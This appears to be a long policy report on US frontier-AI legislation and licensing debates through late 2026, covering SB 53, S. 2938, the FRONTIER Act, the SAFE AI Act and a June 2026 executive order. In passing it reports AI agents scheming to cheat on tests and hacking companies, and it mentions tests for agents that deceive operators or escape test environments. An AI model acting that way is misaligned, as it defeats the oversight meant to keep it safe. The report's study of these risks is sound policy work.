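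| Measure | Test before release | Published plan | Incident report | Outside audit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developer must assess the model | Yes | Within 72 hours | Annual, from 2026 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Only what the developer's plan promises | Yes | Within 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Only what the developer's plan promises | Yes | Within 72 hours | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
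| SB 315 (Illinois) | Only what the developer's plan promises | Yes | Yes | Annual, from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

In September 2026, five legislators behind these laws, including Wiener, jointly urged the companies to slow down. *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026) cited reports of AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests and hacked real companies. The legislators could only urge restraint because their laws do not make a release depend on a model's test results.

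### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Hawley and Blumenthal wanted the Senate to vote on S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. In 2023, the two senators had proposed licensing AI developers. This bill would have the Energy Department test developers' models instead.

S. 2938 would apply to every developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever its revenue. Each would have to take part in a testing program and give the Secretary of Energy anything needed to run the program, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. The duty would begin when a company took steps to start training, so the Department of Energy could ask questions months before the model was ready to test.

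The department's red teams would need expertise comparable to that of "sophisticated malicious actors." They would collect data on how likely a system was to cause an "adverse AI incident," such as a loss of control, a threat to critical infrastructure or an attempt to deceive its operators. The bill's definition also covers "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, which a red team would probably struggle to measure by attacking a model in a laboratory.

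Under Section 4(b), no developer could sell an advanced system or give away its weights without joining the program and supplying what the Secretary had requested. A violator would pay at least $1 million a day. The test would work like a licence in that a company would have to satisfy the government before it could release a system.

The bill requires testing but sets no pass mark, and it gives the Secretary no power to reject a model that does badly. The developer would receive a report on the risks and safety measures the testers identified, and could then release the model.

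The Secretary might make the requirement stricter, because the bill does not define taking part or say that testing must finish before release. If the Secretary decided that a developer had not taken part until it received its final report, the department could delay a launch without formally refusing it, and would face no deadline for finishing the tests. On a looser reading, Alder could hand over Larch one day and start selling it the next. The ban has no start date, so it would apparently apply as soon as the bill became law, up to 90 days before the program had to exist.

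The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of passage, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended standards and licensing requirements. The department would also develop options for managing AI far more capable than humans, including "potential nationalization." Supporters can therefore present S. 2938 as a way to gather evidence before choosing a permanent system, while opponents can see it as a step toward licensing.

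*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the bill as "an exciting step" with a handful of small problems. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) objected that it would make companies spend time and money on precautions that could otherwise go toward keeping America's lead in AI. That burden would depend heavily on how the Secretary interpreted the duty to take part, since companies would face no delay if they could sell their systems during testing.

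Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford University as calling pre-deployment testing important but "not enough," because the government also needs reports of what goes wrong later. S. 2938 would require tests but has no standing system for such reports. California gets incident reports under SB 53, which does not require testing.

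### The FRONTIER Act and its June draft

In early June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft builds on the state laws and would give private evaluators a central role. Like SB 53, it would require companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks.

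The draft would also create "independent verification organizations," private bodies that check developers. CAISI's director would license and oversee them, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner article. The article favors licensed private verifiers over a larger CAISI because the science of testing is immature and needs to be rebuilt quickly and repeatedly.

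In July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It sorts developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers, and each higher tier also has the duties of those below it:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model, including any risk assessments and their results, and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
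- Large developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and have an annual audit.
- Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also hire a licensed verifier.

Registration resembles licensing in that a large developer could not develop or operate a frontier model without a current filing. But the filing mostly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and the bill gives officials no power to refuse it over concerns about the model.

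The verifier would judge whether the company's framework, management, monitoring and fixes kept catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It could examine records and systems and question staff, and would report at least every six months. The Commerce Department could demand an extra assessment after a serious incident or a substantial change to a model. But no clause requires a company to wait for its verifier before releasing a model. If Alder's verifier reported in January, Alder could finish Larch in February and sell it in March, before the next regular report was due in July. The verifier would have to report sooner if it decided that Larch's abilities had made its January findings out of date.

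Under the bill, a risk is acceptable if safeguards ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of both. This could be a lenient standard for a popular product. A one-in-ten chance of a $2 billion cyberattack is an expected loss of $200 million. Expected benefits of $5 billion would outweigh that loss, although few people would call the risk acceptable if the target were a hospital network. The verifier would have to decide how to count deaths and whose benefits to include.

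The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk." A verifier that identified such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, renewable on a new finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and could challenge a final order in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who deliberately broke one could face up to ten years in prison.

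The same section would bar any official, including the president, from using any other legal authority to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Had it been law in June 2026, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls against Anthropic's models on that ground, though it might still have acted for another reason, such as foreign access to sensitive technology.

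*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calls H.R. 9925 "a visibility bill at heart" that now also has strong enforcement power. This description fits the text, since most of the bill is about finding out what companies know, and the power to stop a model applies only in emergencies.

### Preemption

Both versions of the Obernolte-Trahan bill would override state laws. Supporters want a single national standard so that developers don't face different rules in each state. Trahan's office argued in a document quoted by Roll Call that the federal government could better implement rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers, and that state attorneys general would still enforce them. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has also called for a federal answer to the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws," according to Roll Call.

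The June draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor under state legislation into a federal ceiling. Bullock, a legal researcher, thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups.

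The July bill narrowed the clause to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets. The sponsors also dropped the three-year limit, so the override would last indefinitely. A state could no longer require outside testing or make release depend on an outside certificate. It might still be able to order a developer to run its own tests, but the order would be hard to enforce because the state could not require the developer to publish the results or let an outsider check them.

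The timing of preemption could also leave a gap. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June against displacing state laws before the methods and assessors meant to replace them exist, and H.R. 9925 could do that. Its preemption clause has no delayed start, but large developers would have up to a year to publish their frameworks, so California could lose the power to enforce its framework rule a year before the federal version applied. Verifiers might not start work for 18 months or more, because the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write rules for them and very large developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire one.

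In July 2025 the Senate rejected an earlier attempt at preemption, voting 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, 2026).

### Proposals since October 2026

Senator Cantwell's framework of October 7 would give the government a larger role in testing. Roll Call reports that NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, which would then face "continuous" testing by the government and third parties. Independent auditors would confirm that companies met the standards. A committee aide suggested that officials with security expertise might test whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

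The framework is a set of principles with no bill text. Cantwell's staff have left enforcement for later negotiation, though the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Without an enforcement clause, "continuous" testing could range from a duty backed by daily fines to a stronger version of what CAISI already does. The framework is still a considerable change for Cantwell, who co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards earlier in the year.

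Nine days later, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026). Under the draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

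The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is who has to act first. H.R. 9925 lets the Secretary stop a model immediately and requires the company to argue for its return, while Anthropic's draft keeps the model available until the government persuades a judge. The draft's approach protects a company from an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, but it could leave a dangerous model in use while the court considers the case.

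At the start of December, members of Congress put forward stronger proposals. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious frontier AI bills: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which makes it a licensing bill. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

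The clearest proposal for government testing before release is the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards. The bill goes beyond requiring tests, because the Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

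| Proposal | Who tests, and what triggers a test | If a model does badly | Who may block release | Licence for evaluators | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Energy Department; any model above 10²⁶ operations | Developer receives a report | Nobody on the results; the bill bars developers who do not take part | No | No override |
| June 2026 draft | Private verifiers, who report at least twice a year | An attorney general may go to court | A court | Yes, from CAISI | Three-year override of laws on AI development |
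| FRONTIER Act (July) | Private verifiers for very large developers, at least every six months and on demand | Verifier recommends fixes, and refers imminent catastrophic risks to Commerce | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Yes, from Commerce | Override on transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Cantwell's framework | Government and third parties, continuously | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
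| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators | Government may go to court if catastrophe is imminent | A court | No | Override of some laws; Anthropic is revising the wording |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators, before internal or external deployment | Model fails federal standards | Secretary of Commerce | No; they are government evaluators | Stronger laws survive |

### After the November elections

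Congress passed none of these proposals before the elections. In mid-September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me," according to Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI — Trump does not*. He was working on his own bill. That week, Senate negotiators were discussing a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

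Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on September 16 that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the elections. Speaker Johnson had signaled that the House would do nothing on AI before its six-week recess. By September 29 the bipartisan talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the elections, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

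Democrats won control of Congress and will take over in January 2027. Thune will then lose his power over the Senate's schedule. His planned bill was not among the three in Hashim and colleagues' December 4 count. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again, which would let her turn her framework into a bill and hold hearings on it.

S. 2938 is still with the Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a cosponsor in March 2026, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Her own broader Senate AI bill has sections with the same headings as S. 2938's sections on the duty to take part and the evaluation program. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after that. Trahan's revised version no longer has Obernolte's name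 on it, though she has said they are still talking. Both numbered bills expire with the current Congress in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The new majority will still need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who in September called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Maloy's support makes the SAFE AI Act the only bipartisan bill of the three. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so its testing rules would probably start in the summer of 2028.

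## The case for licensing AI developers and the objections to it

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, which had more powerful supporters in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Microsoft and senators of both parties backed it. The main argument for licensing is that some harms are irreversible, so developers must get permission before they release a model. A fine doesn't help people who have already caught an engineered disease, and a recall can't reach every copy of a model whose weights are on the internet.

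Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, gave three reasons why frontier models might need special rules. Dangerous abilities can emerge without the developer expecting or noticing them. Misuse is hard to stop once a model is widely used. Models can also spread quickly, through publication or theft. Penalties work after the fact, whereas a licence is "more anticipatory" and "preventative." The paper compares licensing with the rules for airlines, power plants, banks and drug companies, which must test a drug properly before selling it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses both the construction and operation of commercial reactors, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*.

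Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They wrote that requiring licenses for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. A supporter in 2026 could argue that Mythos Preview's hacking ability and the summer's break-ins are evidence of such harm. It is harder to show that other regulation is inadequate, because Congress has never tried a testing mandate.

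### What a licence could cover

A licence can cover a developer, a training run or a release, and the regulator has to answer a different question for each. The table applies each kind of licence to the imaginary company Alder and its model Larch.

| Licence for | When the company applies | What the regulator decides | Effect on Alder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | Before it starts frontier work | Whether the company's security, testing and management are good enough | Alder needs no separate permission for Larch while it keeps its licence |
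| A training run | Before training starts | Whether the planned model is likely to be dangerous, and whether thieves could steal it | The regulator has to judge Larch before anyone can test it |
| A release | After testing | Whether the dangers found are acceptable, given the safeguards | The regulator can refuse until Alder runs the biological test and deals with the hacking result |

A release licence is the kind of licence most like drug approval, and it rests on the best evidence because the model already exists and people can test it. But it may come too late. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves can steal a model before release, that companies first use models internally and try them out on a small scale, and that companies may never intend to release some models. A release licence would not have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which happened during testing.

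The same paper therefore suggests adding a licence for development and gives two precedents. Experimental aircraft in the United States need a special certificate before anyone can test them. Most people who handle certain dangerous pathogens must register with the government, undergo security checks and accept inspections.

### The proposals of 2023

Luke Muehlhauser included a development licence in his list of policy ideas in April 2023. On May 16, Sam Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that he wanted "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities," as quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. The agency he proposed could also revoke licences.

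In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was less definite, asking the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capability. He wanted companies to test models internally and externally before release and to publish the results. Registration alone would have been much weaker than oversight by the agency he described aloud, since a company can register a model without anyone approving it.

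Senators Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker, all Democrats, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, were among those who supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to Pillsbury. The public seemed open to the idea too. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does with drugs, and a later survey that found 70% support.

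Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) endorsed Altman's call and filled in many of the details. Developers would need licences to train and to deploy the most capable models. They would notify the regulator before large training runs, assess the risks, and have both their own staff and outsiders test the model extensively before release. Microsoft suggested initially using the amount of computation to decide which models needed a licence, but soon replacing this threshold with a measure of what models could do.

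Microsoft also wanted the government to license the data centers where companies test or deploy these models. A regulator can find a large data center more easily than a piece of software, and could require its operator to turn away unlicensed developers. Microsoft had a commercial interest in this proposal. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built the supercomputer in Iowa that OpenAI used to develop GPT-4, so it was better placed than most companies to qualify for a license.

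*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though authorship did not mean endorsing every claim. The paper presented licensing as one option, alongside a regulator empowered to punish companies that broke safety standards.

In September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced a legislative framework, which AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) reproduces. An independent oversight body would license companies that developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," with GPT-4 as the example, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework was broader than Altman's proposal because it covered a model already on sale and some systems that were not especially powerful.

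To get a licence, a company would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The framework did not specify what test result would block a release. The licence applied mainly to developers, so a company with a good testing program might have kept its licence while selling a model that had tested badly.

Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023) supported the framework's licensing plan as "a sensible balance" between protecting the public and advancing innovation. Blumenthal hoped to finish a detailed proposal by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators release bipartisan framework for AI legislation*. The eventual bill, S. 2938, prioritized testing.

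### Whether a licence would stop the right people

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made an early case against licensing in June 2023, in the essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, now on Normal Tech. They argued that a malicious developer would train a model without a licence. The government could watch data centers for large training runs, but it would have to watch smaller and smaller ones as training became cheaper, and other countries would have to do the same.

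Their evidence was about the cost of training AI systems. Between 2012 and 2019, training an image recognition system to a fixed level of performance became 44 times cheaper. They also estimated that training Falcon, then one of the most capable open language models, could cost less than $1 million. Training Falcon took 60 days on 384 graphics processors, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices they quote, $1.44 to $4.10 an hour, this would cost between $0.8 million and $2.3 million, although bulk buyers usually pay less.

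Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that licensing would gain "a few years" at most. If training costs fell as fast as they did for image recognition, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $10 million after a little over four years and $2.3 million after seven. Costs may not fall at the same rate for language models, but the calculation gives a sense of how long a fixed threshold might last.

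Supporters can reply that even a few years would help, because hospitals could use the time to repair software and governments could use it to prepare for biological attacks. The newest abilities also tend to appear first in models that only a few rich companies can afford to train, and those companies have offices, bank accounts and customers, so they can't easily ignore a law. This reply is weaker for foreign developers, since a US licensing rule would not have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2 in China.

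### Protection for large companies

Getting a license takes money and time, and large companies can spare both more easily than small ones. Guha and colleagues compare AI with the drug industry, where one study put the median cost of bringing a new product to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers all research and development, so it overstates the cost of approval alone, but it suggests how a demanding approval system can favor companies that are already rich.

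Narayanan and Kapoor feared that concentration would create new dangers. If thousands of apps depend on one model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they may all reject the same person. Narayanan and Kapoor also saw the companies' lobbying for licensing as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its advantage.

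This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could enforce a licence, because a rule that everyone evaded would not protect any company from competition. Both could still be true if honest start-ups obeyed the rule while criminals and foreign developers ignored it. In that case, licensing would reduce competition and do little for safety.

Supporters of licensing usually reply that the threshold should be set high. A developer that can spend $100 million on training can probably afford an application, and Anderljung and colleagues propose subsidies for smaller organizations. These measures address the expense of licensing better than the delay. A start-up with one product and eight months of cash may not survive a six-month review that would only inconvenience Google.

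A high threshold also leaves gaps. Brookings considered licensing insufficient on its own, especially if it covered only the largest efforts. Guha and colleagues similarly criticized a bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would have licensed only "dominant" platforms with many users and high sales. OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a rule based on market power might have missed it.

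### Open-weight models

Licensing is hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own computers, but it cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded. The developer also cannot monitor how people use those copies. Requiring monitoring and the ability to shut a model down would in effect ban open-weight models above the threshold.

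Such a ban would have drawbacks for safety as well as for competition. Guha and colleagues note that openness has helped people find and fix security flaws in software and that licensing could make it harder for users to expose a model's faults. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted academics, companies and nonprofits to build and evaluate advanced models because they thought a varied group would find more problems than a few licensed firms.

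Supporters of licensing see open weights as the clearest reason to require permission before release, because publishing weights is the only kind of release a developer cannot reverse. The disagreement is largely about the threshold above which a model would need a license. Open models below it would be unaffected, but for those above it, someone has to decide whether the benefit of outside scrutiny outweighs the danger of permanent release. The answer may differ between a model that writes good essays and one that can hack into hospitals.

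### Deciding what is safe enough

A regulator that approves releases needs a standard, and in 2023 there was none. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* argued that Altman's plan "isn't ready for prime time." Guha and colleagues explain that a standard is hard to write because a general-purpose model has no single use for a test to imitate. Engineers design car crash tests to resemble common accidents, but the same AI model might draft contracts and control laboratory equipment.

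Developers also change their models after release, whereas a drug stays the same. An update that fixes one fault may alter the model's behavior elsewhere. Requiring a new license for every update would delay fixes, but requiring none would mean a company could get approval for a cautious version and then change it. The FDA has begun to approve some future changes to AI medical devices in advance. It had approved 950 such devices by August 2024, but most do one narrow job, which makes them much easier to judge than a chatbot.

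Slow review is a related problem. Guha and colleagues report that the FDA's median review time for standard drug applications was 10.1 months in 2018, down from 2.8 years for drug reviews between 1986 and 1992. Even a ten-month review could keep an AI model off the market until a rival had made it obsolete.

Carpenter and Ezell raise similar doubts in *An FDA for AI?*, based on a study of approval systems in general. According to Carpenter's (2024) summary of the paper, the drug model fits AI badly in several ways: the product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms, and risks may spread from one system to another. They object to simply copying drug approval, so their argument does not rule out a version adapted to AI.

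Supporters can argue that a regulator need only test whether a model gives an untrained person substantial help with a biological weapon, and refuse permission if it does, rather than certify that the model is safe for every purpose. Testers would still disagree about how much help is substantial, but they could run an experiment. Licensing the developer avoids more of the difficulty of judging models, because the regulator inspects the company's security and procedures instead. It also protects the public less, since a well-run company can still build a dangerous model.

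### Who would do the judging

The regulator would need people who understand frontier models as well as the developers do, and those people can earn far more working for the developers. Guha and colleagues doubt that the government could hire and keep enough of them. They also expect the number of models above any threshold to grow, and license renewals to add to the work. CAISI is already short of money and staff, even though it does not have to defend its decisions in court, as a licensing regulator would.

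A regulator with too little expertise is also more vulnerable to capture, because it has to rely on companies to explain claims it cannot check. In 2023 Microsoft offered to share its specialized knowledge, which would have helped a new agency define its threshold but would also have given a future licence holder a say in the rules. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge the danger and suggest making regulators wait before they can work for companies they oversaw, rotating staff between jobs, and using independent experts. The Blumenthal-Hawley framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules.

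These measures address loyalty more than skill. Building skill takes money and time, so a government that wanted licensing later would do well to build a strong testing office first.

### Free speech and prior approval

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing something until an official approves it. Software can count as speech. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final decision.

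A developer could argue that model weights deserve the same protection, particularly if it wants to publish them. The government could answer that source code explains an idea to human readers, while weights are billions of numbers that people use only to run a machine. It could also say it was regulating a model's ability to attack computers, regardless of any opinions in its output. These arguments would be stronger for a model sold as a service and weaker if officials began refusing licences over political bias or misinformation.

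In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films because it lacked safeguards such as a quick decision by a judge. If courts treated releasing a model as speech, an AI regulator might also have to meet short deadlines and justify each refusal in court. Both requirements would protect developers, but short deadlines would be hard to reconcile with thorough testing.

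### Licensing beside the weaker instruments

Guha and colleagues examine licensing alongside disclosure, registration and auditing, and find problems with all four. They use "disclosure" mainly to mean giving information to the public, while registration gives it to the government, much as the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 did.

| Instrument | Technical problem | Problem for the government | Main cost or tension |
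|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Some of the information may be impossible to collect | Agencies need experts to check it | It may not work, or may burden some companies too much |
| Registration | The criteria may not match the risk | Large numbers, evasion and overlapping agencies | It informs officials but may weaken independent evaluation |
| Licensing | Standards are hard to set without knowing a model's use | Approving, supervising and revoking licences | It may protect established companies |
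| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Keeping auditors independent | It can be effective but is expensive |

Licensing has most of the same problems as registration, and it adds the harm done when a regulator wrongly refuses a license. Guha and colleagues expect it to have larger side effects on competition and openness than disclosure or registration. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a shorter version of their article, favors incident reporting and outside audits under government oversight because these would let officials learn about risks without a large new agency.

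A requirement called registration can be a licence in practice. The Environmental Protection Agency, for example, "registers" pesticides only after weighing their costs and benefits. A bill to register AI developers would likewise create a licensing system if officials could refuse registration because they thought a model was too dangerous.

### How the backers moved

On May 8, 2025, Altman returned to the Senate to testify before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz. According to a machine-made transcript on Coconote, a senator asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the European Union and create a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process." Altman replied that it would be "disastrous." Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) also reports that he rejected prior government approval, and contrasts this with his support for licensing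 two years earlier.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes Altman's answer more broadly, as a rejection of proposals that developers vet their systems before release. The question's wording does not support that reading. Altman rejected government approval, which is licensing, and did not say that testing itself would be disastrous. The question was also loaded, since few witnesses would defend a process that a senator had just called heavy-handed. Even so, his answer was a clear retreat from asking for an agency that could grant and withdraw licences.

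In the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 119-143*, Altman accepted a "risk-based approach" to regulation and asked for rules that do "not slow us down." When Senator Cantwell asked whether NIST needed to set standards, he answered, "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." Brad Smith, the Microsoft president who had backed the 2023 licensing plan, supported NIST standards and otherwise focused on electricity, training and exports.

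*A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, by thezvi, quotes Peter Wildeford's guess that Altman was mainly representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That mood had changed since 2023, when senators asked how to restrain AI, and the 2025 hearing was about beating China. OpenAI also had more to lose from a delay, with more than 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. None of this shows whether Altman's first position was sincere or whether the arguments for it had weakened.

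In 2023 Altman had wanted a licence for models above a threshold of capability, but by September 2026 he was praising a voluntary arrangement. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that he called the administration's review of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process." OpenAI had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical," the first time it had given a model that rating, and considered the model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Altman was still content with the review, which President Trump's order expressly kept from becoming a licence.

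Some researchers have worked on lighter rules. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, discusses registration for frontier models and for autonomous agents in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026). She also discusses "regulatory markets," in which governments set goals and license private regulators that compete to oversee companies.

Among the bills of late 2026, Schiff's MONITOR Act is the clearest case for licensing AI models. The SAFE AI Act comes close because it would let the Secretary of Commerce block a model.

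## The case against government approval and the executive order of June 2026

In 2026, opponents of government approval had more influence over federal policy than the sponsors of licensing bills did. The most prominent was David Sacks, a technology entrepreneur who had been President Trump's "AI czar" and by June co-chaired the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. He argued mainly about speed, saying in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* that the United States could lose its lead with "an FDA for AI." He said "every month counts" because, by his estimate, that lead was six to nine months.

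On those figures, a 90-day review would erase between a third and a half of the lead, and a 30-day review between a ninth and a sixth. If every American model came out 30 days later, the gap between American and Chinese products would shrink by 30 days once, not with each new model, unless lost revenue slowed later research. A company can also keep training its next model during a review, so the delay would mainly affect sales and what the company learns from customers. Lost sales can still matter, and RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, warned in June that limits on releasing and exporting American models could help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad.

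Sacks also doubted that the danger justified the burden of government approval. He compared AI to climate change, saying people invoked both as an "imminent catastrophe" to demand government intervention with "very little evidence to support it." But he said he was open to evidence, and he placed Anthropic's Mythos "at the level of a cyber weapon." This helps explain why he opposed an approval agency but accepted a narrow review of models' hacking ability.

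Opponents also expect approval to favor large companies. Critics of licensing argued in 2023 that such companies could more easily handle the fees, paperwork and waiting time. In 2026 the administration gave large companies another advantage by showing them the rules for its new review and leaving out most small developers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organizations warned President Trump that this could "entrench the use of models created by the largest AI labs."

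Another fear was that a voluntary review would become compulsory. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Sacks told President Trump in May that voluntary vetting would act as a de facto licensing regime and that a future administration could easily make it mandatory. Once the government has a test, a threshold and staff who receive unreleased models, a later president or Congress has much less to set up before requiring review. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* also describes the June order as scaffolding for a mandatory system, but counts this in the order's favor.

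The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the power that approval would give a president. A company that cannot earn money from a model until officials clear it has a strong reason to give them what they want. Officials might first ask for protection against hacking and later for changes in what the model may say about politics. Even a one-day review would create this problem. Published criteria and quick access to a judge would reduce it, but the review the administration set up in 2026 had neither.

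### From Mythos to a cancelled signing

The order grew out of a voluntary decision by Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations instead of the public. The model had reportedly exposed thousands of serious weaknesses in large technology companies' software, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Anthropic helped the companies repair them through a program called Project Glasswing. The administration's review would likewise let defenders use a dangerous model before attackers could buy it.

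By May 20 the White House had a draft order ready for the president. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the order would set up voluntary vetting of unreleased models but postpone deciding what to do if a model turned out to be dangerous. The right was divided over government review. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders allied with President Trump urged him to sign and called for stronger oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

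President Trump cancelled the signing on May 21, a few hours before it was due. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI had all spoken to him since the previous evening. According to The Decoder, Sacks had received a briefing on the draft and at first signaled that he could accept it, but changed his mind late the night before the ceremony. President Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want "to get in the way of that lead."

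News outlets reported other reasons. Politico wrote that several chief executives could not attend and would have sent lower-ranking staff. An industry source told Axios that people questioned why the Treasury Department, which had little obvious expertise in software security, would lead the work on fixing vulnerabilities. The same source said it was unclear whether a company that gave the government a model for 90 days could also share it with allied countries that wanted to run their own safety tests.

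### Why the May draft was not mandatory

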